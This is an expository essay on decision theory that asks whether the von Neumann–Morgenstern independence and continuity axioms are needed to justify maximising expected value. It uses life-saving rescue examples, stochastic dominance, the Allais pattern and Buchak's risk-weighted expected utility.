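# Are the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence and continuity axioms needed to justify maximising expected value?

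## The question, and the difference between value and utility

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. One of its oldest rules is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among risky options satisfy a few axioms, including independence and continuity, chooses as if maximising the expectation of a quantity they called utility. Some writers on ethics think the older rule follows from this theorem. We need to distinguish value from utility to judge whether it does, and whether the older rule needs the theorem at all.

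### One life for certain, or an even chance of three

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Christian Tarsney (2019) compares two rescues. One saves a single life for certain. The other has a 0.5 probability of saving three lives and otherwise saves nobody. In this example, only the number of lives saved matters, saving more is always better, and every life counts the same.

A little vocabulary makes the comparison exact. The value of an outcome is its payoff, here the number of lives saved. A prospect is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities, so the first rescue is the prospect (1 life, probability 1) and the second is (3 lives, probability 0.5; 0 lives, probability 0.5). If a prospect has payoffs v₁, …, vₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected value is

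p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

The certain rescue has an expected value of 1 × 1 = 1 life, and the gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 lives. Someone who ranks prospects by expected value alone is risk-neutral and would choose the gamble.

Expected utility has the same form as expected value, but a utility function u first turns each payoff into another number, which gives p₁u(v₁) + … + pₙu(vₙ). The function has to rise as the payoff rises, since more lives are always better, but its graph may curve. If u is the square root, the certain rescue scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, so the certain rescue wins. If u is the square, the gamble wins by 4.5 to 1. Two rescuers can therefore both maximise expected utility and choose differently. In general, if saving nobody has utility 0, the certain rescue wins whenever u(1) is more than half of u(3). Expected utility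 is guaranteed to rank every pair of prospects as expected value does only when u is a straight line.

### Where the payoffs come from

Payoffs are fixed, in the sense used here, when ethics or counting determines their values independently of anyone's attitude to risk, as when we count the number of lives saved. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson describes a choice between two charities. A $50 donation to the first will certainly cure one person of blindness, while the same donation to the second has a 1-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson treats the value of each outcome as proportional to the number cured, because the outcomes differ in nothing else and because curing one more person does just as much good however many others have been cured. The expected values are then 1 for the first donation and 1.01 for the second.

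That calculation requires more than an ordering of outcomes. Knowing that saving three lives is better than saving one, and saving one better than saving none, does not tell us how much better, and we need those differences in value to calculate an average. We do not need a natural zero or unit, since counting lives in dozens, or starting the count at seven, changes no ranking. That each life saved adds the same value is a substantive claim, and Tarsney points out that even the stipulations of the rescue case do not logically guarantee it. A person could care only about saving lives, always want to save more, be indifferent as to which of any two people to save, and still hold that the tenth rescue adds less value than the first. That view would be odd, and Wilkinson finds its denial overwhelmingly plausible, but ruling it out requires an ethical judgement. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize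 Expected Moral Value*, notes a further assumption, that different kinds of moral value, and the value at stake for different people, can be added up into a single number. Zhao calls this controversial, though standard among those who work on the problem. Anyone who rejects it has no single value to take the expectation of, so the question of what justifies maximising expected value does not arise for them.

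People who turn down a gamble for money can usually say that the second million would do less for them than the first. Once the payoffs are fixed, this familiar reason for caution is no longer available. Zhao describes a game-show contestant who is playing for a charity and has already won $50,000. The contestant can walk away, or stake the winnings on a question worth $1 million, with a 10 per cent chance of answering it correctly. Every $5 buys another mosquito net, and each dollar does as much good as the one before. Playing on has an expected value of $100,000 worth of good, twice that of stopping. The contestant cannot justify stopping by saying that the later dollars matter less, yet Zhao observes that stopping seems morally permissible. The intuition in favour of caution therefore remains even when the payoffs are fixed, and a defender of expected value needs an argument against it.

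### Utility as a summary of preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derive utilities from preferences between lotteries. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) explain the procedure in *What Is Risk Aversion?* Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. We find the lottery between A and C that the person likes exactly as much as B. If that lottery gives A a chance of 3/4, then B lies three quarters of the way up the utility scale from C to A. For example, let A be three lives saved, B one life and C none, and suppose a rescuer is indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 0.6 chance of saving three, with none saved otherwise. Saving one life is then 0.6 of the way from none to three on the utility scale, but only a third of the way by number of lives. These figures are consistent because the first depends on what the rescuer is willing to risk, while the second is just a count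 of lives saved.

A single number of the first kind can have more than one cause. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst tells him that he must be averse to risk. The gambler disagrees. He says a second and third copy would be worth almost nothing to him, so the offer amounts to an even chance of losing something he values and gaining very little. Tarsney's rescue has the same odds and quantities. A rescuer who prefers to save one life for certain makes the same choice as the gambler, and under the theorem both would have the same sort of curved utility function. But the rescuer can't give the gambler's explanation, because the second and third lives are worth as much to the rescuer as the first.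 If payoffs are fixed on an equal-step scale, any curve in the utility function has to express an attitude to risk.

Decision theorists sometimes answer that utility is only meant to represent preferences, so it does not matter why the utility function is curved. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that people also use the theory to explain and recommend choices, and for those purposes the reasons do matter. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead represents attitudes to risk separately from utility. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Wilkinson sets out alongside the orthodox theory, starts from the worst payoff and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to lives saved, the gamble in the rescue case scores 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, less than the certain rescue's 1, so the rescuer can be cautious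 even with a linear utility function.

The word "utility" has caused much confusion here because moral philosophers have long used it to mean welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that a total utilitarian who accepts expected utility theory is not logically required to give twice the utility to an outcome with twice the welfare, since any increasing function of total welfare can serve as the utility function. The entry keeps the phrase "expected value" for cases in which utility agrees with some independent measure of how good the outcomes are, which is also the sensible usage for the rescue. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) says that Expected Value Theory requires someone pursuing dollars to give up a sure $49 for a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, while orthodox expected utility theory lets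 a risk-averse person keep the $49.

Tarsney calls the general view that one should rank options by their expectations *expectationalism*, and distinguishes two versions. *Primitive* expectationalism takes the values of outcomes as given independently of any ranking of risky prospects, for instance by ethical criteria, and says to maximise their expectation. *Axiomatic* expectationalism starts with a ranking of prospects that obeys certain axioms, and treats utilities as numbers that represent that ranking. The two can recommend the same option, but they differ in whether the numbers explain the ranking or are derived from it. On the primitive view, the gamble is the better rescue because its expected value is 1.5 and the alternative's is 1. On the axiomatic view, which rescue has the higher expected utility depends on the rescuer's preferences among prospects, and those preferences may favour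 either.

This is why Zhao calls it "badly mistaken" to derive the maximising of expected moral value from the orthodox theory of rational choice. In a line Zhao quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern said they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The philosopher Jamie Dreier, also quoted by Zhao, concludes that "maximise expected utility" is peculiar advice, because people who obey the axioms already follow it and people who don't have no utility function to maximise. People can disobey primitive expectationalism, by contrast, so it needs a defence. Tarsney doubts that either version has supplied one, since the usual defence of the primitive view relies on a long run of choices that no actual person faces, and the axiomatic view is not meant to settle how much risk to take with lives.

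### Stochastic dominance

Some comparisons of prospects need neither a utility function nor an equal-step scale. One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if, for every payoff level, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. (This is first-order stochastic dominance. The rest of this report does not use the weaker, higher-order relations.) Tarsney illustrates it with two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails. The Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. Both tickets are certain to pay at least $0, and both have a 0.5 chance of paying at least $1. The Tails ticket dominates because it also has a 0.5 chance of paying at least $2, while the Heads ticket has no chance of doing so.

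If the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays nothing and the Heads ticket pays a dollar. The Tails ticket therefore lacks the stricter property of *statewise* dominance, which requires a prospect to be at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Stochastic dominance depends on how the payoffs rank and how likely each is, not on which states produce them or how far apart they are, so the Tails ticket would still dominate if its prize were $1.01. Hardly any decision theorist would defend buying the Heads ticket, and Buchak's theory and the orthodox one both rule it out.

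However, the test does not rank the two rescues. The certain rescue has the better chance of saving at least one life (1 against 0.5), and the gamble has the better chance of saving at least two (0.5 against 0), so neither dominates. Dominance by itself also fails to rank the options in a far more lopsided case of Tarsney's, in which one option saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 and the other saves ten with probability 0.51. The expected values are 500 and 5.1 lives, but the second option has a slightly better chance of saving somebody. Some decision theorists would say that which option people should prefer is a question for ethics. Tarsney replies that somebody has to answer it, and that a complete theory of choice under uncertainty must recommend the first option.

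### Sufficient, or necessary?

The question of whether the axioms are needed to justify maximising expected value has two parts. The first is whether they are *sufficient*, and the square-root rescuer shows that they are not. This rescuer accepts that the payoffs are fixed and maximises an expected utility, and so satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These include independence (mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never changes their order) and continuity (if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and some are worse). Yet the rescuer prefers saving one life for certain to gambling on three.

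The other question is whether the axioms are *necessary*. A risk-neutral ranking satisfies both independence and continuity, whatever the reasons for adopting it, at least while every expected value is finite. The expected value of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected values, so mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportion cannot reverse their order. The dispute is over whether one has to assume the axioms, or whether they follow from other premises that lead to expected value.

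Orthodox decision theorists assume the independence and continuity axioms and leave attitudes to risk open. Buchak gives up independence and regards some caution like the rescuer's as rational. The economist John Harsanyi started from a principle now called *ex ante* Pareto, according to which a prospect that is better for each person is better overall. Zhao argues that, because any one choice belongs to a long series, all but the extraordinarily risk-averse would want the option with higher expected value taken every time. Wilkinson replies that in many cases, including decisions with especially high stakes, this argument does not rule out risk aversion. Tarsney proposes relying on stochastic dominance alone, because uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains can make an option with higher expected value dominant when it would not be in isolation. Another argument derives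 risk-neutrality from dominance together with background independence, the principle that adding the same independent background prospect to two options never changes their order.

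## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves and what it leaves open

The square-root rescuer can obey every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and still be cautious, because the theorem constructs a utility function from a ranking of prospects without using the sizes of the payoffs.

### The four axioms

The theorem concerns all prospects that assign probabilities to a given finite list of outcomes. A ≿ B means that prospect A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B that A is better, and A ~ B that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. If a rescuer tosses a fair coin to decide between saving one life for certain and taking an even chance of saving three or nobody, the mixture has a 0.5 chance of saving one life, a 0.25 chance of saving three and a 0.25 chance of saving nobody.

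The axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Independence*: for any A, B and C, and any probability p greater than 0, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αA + (1 − α)C ≻ B ≻ βA + (1 − β)C.

Completeness is the axiom that any two prospects can be compared. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, finds this more convincing for similar options, such as two pension plans, than for very different ones, such as curing cancer and eradicating poverty. He also quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms because it requires comparisons even for choices that nobody will ever face. The worry has less force here because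 the prospects are very similar, differing only in the number of lives saved. Few people dispute transitivity, and its usual defence is that someone who violates it could end up paying repeatedly to return to the same position.

Under independence, what two prospects have in common should not affect how we rank them. Both mixtures lead to C with probability 1 − p, so only the remaining part, where one leads to A and the other to B, should matter. Buchak's theory violates this. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to lives saved, the certain rescue of one life scores 1, and the gamble, an even chance of saving three, scores 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with saving three lives for certain. The certain rescue becomes an even chance of saving one life or three, which scores 1 + 2 × 0.5² = 1.5. The gamble becomes a 0.75 chance of saving three, which scores 3 × 0.75²,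 or about 1.69, so it now ranks above the certain rescue even though both options changed in the same way.

Continuity requires that no outcome be so bad that a person should refuse every gamble involving it, however small its probability. Stefánsson discusses the old objection that many people say they would not accept any chance of death for £10. He replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and so would accept a very small chance of being killed by a car. He states the axiom slightly differently, saying that some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Projective Expected Utility* (2008) has the two-mixture form used above. Given the other axioms, the two forms are equivalent.

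Stefánsson also lists a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Under this axiom, a prize for three heads in a row is as good as the same prize for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn with seven white ones, since the chance is 1 in 8 either way. Here the definition of a prospect as a list of payoffs with their probabilities already implies this. A drawback of the definition is that it cannot represent someone's liking or dislike for the process of gambling itself.

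### From the axioms to a utility function

Suppose a rescue can save nobody, one person or three people. The proof begins by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Independence then implies that, between two gambles that can only result in the best or worst outcome, the one with the higher chance of the best is better. For example, a 0.7 chance of saving three people and a 0.6 chance of doing so differ only in a 0.1 slice of probability, in which the first gamble saves three people and the second saves nobody.

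To find a utility for saving one life, suppose we gradually raise the chance of saving three from 0 to 1, with nobody saved otherwise. At first this gamble is worse than saving one life for certain, and by the end it is better. Let p* be the boundary between the two ranges. If the gamble at p* were better than saving one life for certain, continuity would let us mix in a small chance of the worst outcome and still have something better, so the boundary would be lower than p*. If it were worse, continuity would let us mix in a small chance of the best outcome and still have something worse, so the boundary would be higher than p*. Both cases contradict the definition of p*, so by completeness the gamble at p* is as good as saving one life for certain. The utility of saving one life is then p*, which we can again suppose is 0.6.

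Independence now does its main work. Consider a prospect with a 0.2 chance of saving three people, a 0.5 chance of saving one and a 0.3 chance of saving nobody. Since saving one life is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of saving three, independence lets us substitute the second for the first inside the prospect without making it better or worse. The result contains only the best and worst outcomes, and its total chance of saving three is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. That total is also the expected utility of the original prospect. In general, a prospect with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is exactly as good as a chance

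p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. A higher chance of the best outcome is better, so the prospect with the higher expected utility is better. The linear averaging in expected utility theory comes from this substitution. Each utility is itself a probability of getting the best outcome, and the formula adds up the ways of getting it.

The converse also holds. If a ranking follows the expectation of some utility function, it satisfies all four axioms. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, divides the proof into three parts, showing that the utility function exists, that it is essentially unique, and that any such function yields a ranking that obeys the axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient.

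The utility function is "essentially unique" in the sense that if u represents a ranking, so does au + b for any positive number a and any b, and no other function does. Bonanno (2015), in the textbook *Game Theory*, proves that no other function does by rescaling two candidate functions so that both give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, and supposing that they still differ somewhere. For example, suppose the worst outcome is saving nobody, the best is saving three people, and the functions give saving one person utilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Under the first function, saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of saving three, but under the second the 0.6 chance is better, so the two functions cannot represent the same ranking. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences in utility are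 not. Under the first function, the step from saving nobody to saving one person is one and a half times as large as the step from saving one to saving three, whatever scale we use.

Bonanno also shows how the theorem lets us infer one preference from another. Put in terms of lives, suppose a rescuer prefers a 0.75 chance of saving three people and otherwise saving one to a 0.8 chance of saving three and otherwise saving nobody. If we set u(3) = 1 and u(0) = 0, this preference implies that 0.75 + 0.25u(1) > 0.8, so u(1) > 0.2. The rescuer must therefore also prefer saving one person for certain to a 0.2 chance of saving three. This inference doesn't establish which preference the rescuer should start from.

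### Three rescuers who obey every axiom

The axioms concern only how prospects rank and the probabilities of their outcomes, not how many lives an outcome saves. As long as saving more lives is always better, we can use any utility function that increases with the number of lives saved, since ranking prospects by its expectation satisfies every axiom. Tarsney emphasises that this holds even if the objective value of saving n lives is exactly proportional to n, and that the function can curve upwards or downwards as sharply as we like.

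Here are three such functions. Whenever a prospect's stated probability falls short of 1, it otherwise saves nobody.

| Utility of saving n lives | Prefers | Rejects | Expected utilities | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n | 1 life for certain | 3 lives at 0.5 | 1 against 0.87 | 1 against 1.5 |
| 1 − exp(−n) | 10 lives at 0.51 | 1,000 lives at 0.5 | 0.50998 against 0.5 | 5.1 against 500 |
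| exp(5n) | 1,001 lives at 0.01 | 1,000 lives for certain | 1.48 × e⁵⁰⁰⁰ against e⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 10.01 against 1,000 |

The square-root rescuer is fairly moderate in their risk aversion. They would give up saving one life for certain if the chance of saving three were more than 1/√3, or about 0.58, whereas a risk-neutral rescuer needs a chance of more than a third. They would also give it up for an even chance of saving ten people, which has an expected utility of about 1.58, compared with 1 for saving one life for certain.

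The rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) would refuse even that gamble. Saving one life has a utility of about 0.63, saving ten has more than 0.9999, and no number of lives reaches 1. An even chance of saving any number of people is therefore worth less than 0.5, while a 0.51 chance of saving ten is worth slightly more than 0.5. Once ten lives can be saved, this rescuer cares about almost nothing except the probability of saving them, and would give up 990 further lives to raise that probability by one percentage point. Subtracting 1 from the function gives −exp(−n), which represents the same ranking and is an example of *exponential utility*. The rescuer is equally averse to risk at every level, because adding k lives to every payoff multiplies every utility by exp(−k).

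The utility function exp(5n) is extreme in the other direction. Each additional life multiplies utility by e⁵, or about 148, so any chance above 1 in 148 of saving 1,001 people beats saving 1,000 for certain. A 1-in-100 chance is therefore enough, even though it leaves a 0.99 chance that everyone dies. That 0.99 chance barely affects expected utility, because saving nobody has a utility of 1 and saving 1,000 has a utility of e⁵⁰⁰⁰. Any coefficient above about 4.6 gives the same choice.

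All three rescuers can agree that every life counts the same and that each one saved adds the same amount of value. They would make the same choices whenever the outcomes were certain. Tarsney uses the second and third pairs of prospects to show how little the axioms settle about lives. He grants that the freedom they leave has some appeal, because someone who accepts the axioms can decline to pursue tiny chances of enormous payoffs. But the axioms permit that refusal only because they permit every attitude to risk.

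### What the axioms forbid in a single choice

Tarsney notes that, if we know nothing about a person's other preferences, they can satisfy the axioms and prefer option O to option P if and only if P does not stochastically dominate O. For the preference to be strict, the two prospects must also differ. More precisely, some increasing utility function gives O a higher expected utility than P if and only if there is some payoff level that O is more likely than P to reach.

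The proof for finite prospects takes a few lines. List all the payoffs that either prospect can yield, from lowest to highest, as x₀, x₁, …, xₘ. Let dₖ be the step in utility from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ, which is positive because the utility function is increasing. A prospect always yields at least u(x₀), and it adds the step dₖ whenever its payoff is xₖ or higher. If O(xₖ) is the chance that O yields at least xₖ, the expected utility of O is therefore

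u(x₀) + d₁O(x₁) + … + dₘO(xₘ).

Write P(xₖ) for the corresponding chance under P and subtract. The expected utility of O exceeds that of P by

d₁[O(x₁) − P(x₁)] + … + dₘ[O(xₘ) − P(xₘ)].

If O never has the higher chance of reaching a level, every bracket is zero or negative. Every step is positive, so the sum can't be positive, and no increasing utility function gives O the higher expected utility. Now suppose that at some level xⱼ, O has the higher chance, by an amount g. Choose a utility function whose step up to xⱼ is 1 and whose other steps all have the same positive size ε. The step up to xⱼ contributes g to the sum. Each of the other m − 1 steps can subtract at most ε, because no two probabilities differ by more than 1. If ε is small enough that (m − 1)ε is less than g, the sum is positive and this function gives O the higher expected utility.

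The same calculation explains the three rescuers' preferences. Compared with a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives, a 0.51 chance of saving ten gives a 0.01 higher chance of saving at least ten and a 0.5 lower chance of saving 1,000. A rescuer prefers it if the step in utility from none to ten is more than 50 times the step from ten to 1,000. With the utility function 1 − exp(−n), the first step is about 22,000 times the second. In the third case, the step from 1,000 lives to 1,001 has to be more than 99 times the step from none to 1,000, and with exp(5n) it is about 147 times as large. With the square-root function, the first life adds more utility than the next two together, which is all that rescuer's preference requires.

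So between two options considered alone, the axioms rule out only what stochastic dominance already rules out. Tarsney also calls independence and continuity "global" constraints because they apply to the whole pattern of a person's preferences, whereas dominance applies to one pair of options at a time.

That contrast matters once there is a third option. Suppose a rescuer can save one person for certain, take an even chance of saving two, or take a mixed option with a 0.2 chance of saving two, a 0.5 chance of saving one and a 0.3 chance of saving nobody. Neither alternative dominates the mixed option, because it has a better chance than the certain rescue of saving two people and a better chance than the gamble of saving at least one. But no increasing utility function gives it a higher expected utility than both. If saving nobody has utility 0, the mixed option beats the certain rescue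 only if saving two people has more than 2.5 times the utility of saving one, and it beats the gamble only if this ratio is less than 5/3. The axioms therefore exclude the mixed option, although a rule that rejects only dominated options would allow it. They do not settle the choice between the certain rescue and the gamble.

### What would make utility linear

One reply is that the theorem was never meant to settle how much risk to take. Bonanno holds that rationality cannot dictate whether someone should be averse to risk, neutral or fond of it, because an attitude to risk is just a preference, and preferences are not open to dispute. That seems reasonable for gambles with one's own money, but it is much less persuasive for the rescuer who leaves 1,000 people with a 99 per cent chance of dying, since the risk falls on others. Decision theorists who pass this question to ethics have a better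 answer, which is that the attitude to risk comes from ethics and the axioms make it consistent. But this requires an ethical premise about risk. The claim that every life adds the same value is not enough, since all three rescuers accept it despite their different attitudes to risk.

Given the axioms, a modest-looking premise would be enough to make utility linear in the number of people saved. Suppose that, for every number n from 1 upwards, saving n people for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving n − 1 or n + 1. Then u(n) is halfway between u(n − 1) and u(n + 1), so each additional person saved adds the same utility. The premise concerns only even-odds bets that gain or lose one life, but together with the axioms it also determines how to treat a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001 people.

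This argument needs the axioms, because without independence the judgement about even bets does not extend to other odds. Suppose a rescuer follows Buchak's theory, with utility equal to lives saved and a risk function for which r(0.5) = 0.5 and r(0.1) = 0.05. This rescuer accepts every one of the even bets as fair, but values a 0.1 chance of saving ten people at half a life, when its expected value is one life.

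A different reply identifies utility with goodness. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), John Broome argues that the "better than" relation between prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent it. This leaves open whether that function measures *how much* good there is. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992), Broome uses the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis", after Daniel Bernoulli, for the further claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expectation of good. If this hypothesis is true, the utilities that represent our rankings of risky prospects are amounts of good, up to a choice of zero and unit.

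Someone could make Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition, arguing that we can't make sense of amounts of good apart from the risks worth taking for them. But then the hypothesis would give no grounds for criticising any of the three rescuers, because each maximises the expectation of something, and by this definition that something is the amount of good. The square-root rescuer would also have to say that the second and third lives together add less good than the first, and so abandon the assumption that the payoffs are fixed. Anyone who keeps that assumption must treat Bernoulli's hypothesis as a substantive claim that the utility governing risky choices agrees with a measure of value obtained without reference to risk.

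Economists have debated a similar claim about individual welfare. The mathematician Franz Alt constructed a utility function by comparing the sizes of improvements rather than gambles. An argument associated with R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa holds that such a function need not match von Neumann and Morgenstern's. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) examines an axiom of Harsanyi's under which the two functions coincide. The axiom implies that the attitude to risk in ethical judgements must be the same as the individual's own. The paper finds this doubtful, because people acting on behalf of society ought to be more careful than they are in their private affairs.

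Connecting the two measures in the rescue case again requires the premise about even bets. If going from n − 1 lives saved to n is exactly as large an improvement as going from n to n + 1, Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that an even chance of saving n − 1 or n + 1 lives is neither better nor worse than saving n for certain. A cautious rescuer agrees that the improvements are equal but denies that this makes the bet fair, so the equality alone cannot settle the disagreement.

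Broome thinks expected utility theory alone cannot establish the hypothesis, so he looks for support in how we weigh good in other contexts, between people and between times in a life. His model is Harsanyi's theorem, which makes overall utility a sum of individual utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observe that the best-defended forms of utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's, are risk-neutral. Their risk-neutrality comes from premises about how the good of different people combines, which are not part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

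## What independence and continuity require across several choices

The three rescuers make some strange choices, but no single choice breaks an axiom. Independence and continuity are what Tarsney calls global constraints, so we can find a violation only by comparing someone's preferences in different choices.

### The Allais pattern in lives

Suppose a rescuer can either save 100 people for certain or attempt a riskier rescue, with a 0.10 chance of saving 150, a 0.89 chance of saving 100 and a 0.01 chance of saving nobody. On another day, the rescuer can take either a 0.11 chance of saving 100 people or a 0.10 chance of saving 150, and saves nobody if the attempt fails. The certain rescue is appealing on the first day because the riskier one could save nobody. On the second day, failure is likely either way, so it may seem worth accepting one more percentage point of risk for a chance to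 save fifty more people. The economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices with this structure in 1953, using sums of money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that many people prefer the safe option in Allais's first pair and the larger prize in the second.

Neither preference favours a dominated option. The certain hundred has the better chance of saving at least 100 people (1 against 0.99), and the ambitious rescue has the better chance of saving 150. On the second day the chances of saving at least 100 are 0.11 and 0.10, and again only the bolder option can save 150. Yet no utility function gives both preferences. If u(0) = 0, preferring the certain hundred requires

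u(100) > 0.10u(150) + 0.89u(100),

which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(150). Preferring the 0.10 chance of saving 150 requires exactly the opposite, 0.10u(150) > 0.11u(100).

To see where independence comes in, imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles how many people each option saves.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
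| 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambitious rescue | 0 | 150 | 100 | 104 |
| 0.11 chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.10 chance of 150 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 15 |

On each day, the two options have the same result for tickets 12 to 100, so independence requires the rescuer to ignore those tickets. On the other eleven, the rescuer faces the same choice both days, between saving 100 people for certain and a 10/11 chance of saving 150. Someone who obeys the axioms can therefore be cautious on both days or bold on both. A risk-neutral rescuer is bold on both, which saves four more people in expectation each time, while the rescuer with utility 1 − exp(−n) is cautious on both.

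The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to Allais's choices. We can reject expected utility theory, judge the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears. Redescription is somewhat plausible for money, since a person who turned down a certain million and won nothing would feel regret, and winning nothing with regret is worse than just winning nothing. It isn't available here, because the payoff is the number of people saved, and it makes no difference to those who drown whether their rescuer turned down a certainty. We therefore have to give up either the pattern of choices or the independence axiom.

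### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak keeps the pattern. To score a prospect under her theory, we list its payoffs from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and write Pₖ for the chance of getting at least xₖ. The prospect's risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function r never falls as probability rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to lives saved, the four options score as follows:

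- 100 for certain: 100
- Ambitious rescue: 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 50 = 98.51
- 0.11 chance of 100: 0.11² × 100 = 1.21
- 0.10 chance of 150: 0.10² × 150 = 1.50

So Buchak's rescuer takes the certain hundred on the first day and the 0.10 chance of 150 on the second. On both days the riskier option adds a 0.10 chance of saving fifty more lives, which raises the score by 0.5, but lowers the chance of saving the first hundred by one percentage point. That reduction lowers the score by 1.99 points when the chance falls from 1 to 0.99, but by only 0.21 when it falls from 0.11 to 0.10. Any exponent between about 1.52 and 4.25, not just 2, produces the same two choices.

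Fixed payoffs strengthen the case for Buchak's theory. An expected-utility maximiser who takes the certain hundred must assign fifty further lives less than a tenth of the utility of the first hundred, although they are half as many. Buchak's rescuer can make the same choice and still count every life equally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains Buchak's view, a person who knows how good and how likely the outcomes are must still decide how much weight to give to what happens if things go badly, compared with what happens if they go well, and more than one answer is reasonable.

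A theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin also supports Buchak's view. Suppose a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they already were. Rabin proved that this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Similarly, an expected-utility maximiser who would always refuse to stake 100 lives on an even chance of saving 110 more, however many people were already safe, would also have to refuse to stake 1,000 on an even chance of saving a billion. On Buchak's theory, a rescuer with r(p) = p² and linear utility refuses the smaller bet but accepts the larger one once it offers more than 3,000 further lives. Although the theory gives up independence, it has its own representation theorem, which uses weaker conditions and recovers the utility function and the risk function separately from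 a person's preferences.

But squaring the probabilities is a severe form of caution. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, compares saving one person for certain with spinning a roulette wheel that has a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. The expected values are 1 and about 1.03, but the spin scores only 38/37², or about 0.03, and would have to save more than 1,369 people to beat the certain rescue. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that the theory applies only when the outcomes include everything that matters, and that in this setting it does not easily produce the usual Allais preferences. Once the outcome includes how the rest of the world turns out, even the certain hundred has an uncertain outcome. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that for a person who ranks extended courses of action, the theory recommends nearly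 the same choices as expected utility theory.

### An agent who breaks continuity

Continuity excludes a different kind of caution, such as that of a rescuer who first maximises the chance of saving at least one person and considers the expected number of lives saved only to break ties.

This rescuer never prefers a dominated prospect. If one prospect dominates another, its chance of saving at least one person is at least as high. If that chance is higher, the rescuer prefers the dominant prospect. If the chances are equal, the dominant prospect still has the higher expected number of people saved, because that number is the chance of saving at least one person, plus the chance of saving at least two, and so on.

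The rescuer also obeys independence. Suppose we mix each of two prospects with the same third prospect, giving the original prospect probability p in each mixture. The difference in the chance of saving anyone and the difference in the expected number saved are both multiplied by p. Neither difference changes sign, and a tie remains a tie, so the rescuer ranks the mixtures in the same order as the original prospects.

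The rescuer's preferences violate continuity, though. The rescuer prefers saving 100 people to saving one, and saving one to saving none. Continuity then requires some mixture of saving 100 and saving nobody to be better than saving one person for certain. But every such mixture has some chance of saving nobody, so the rescuer prefers to save one for certain, even over a 0.999999 chance of saving 100. No utility function can represent these preferences. If u(0) = 0, u(1) would have to be at least pu(100) for every p below 1, so u(1) would have to be at least u(100). Saving 100 people for certain would then be no better than saving one.

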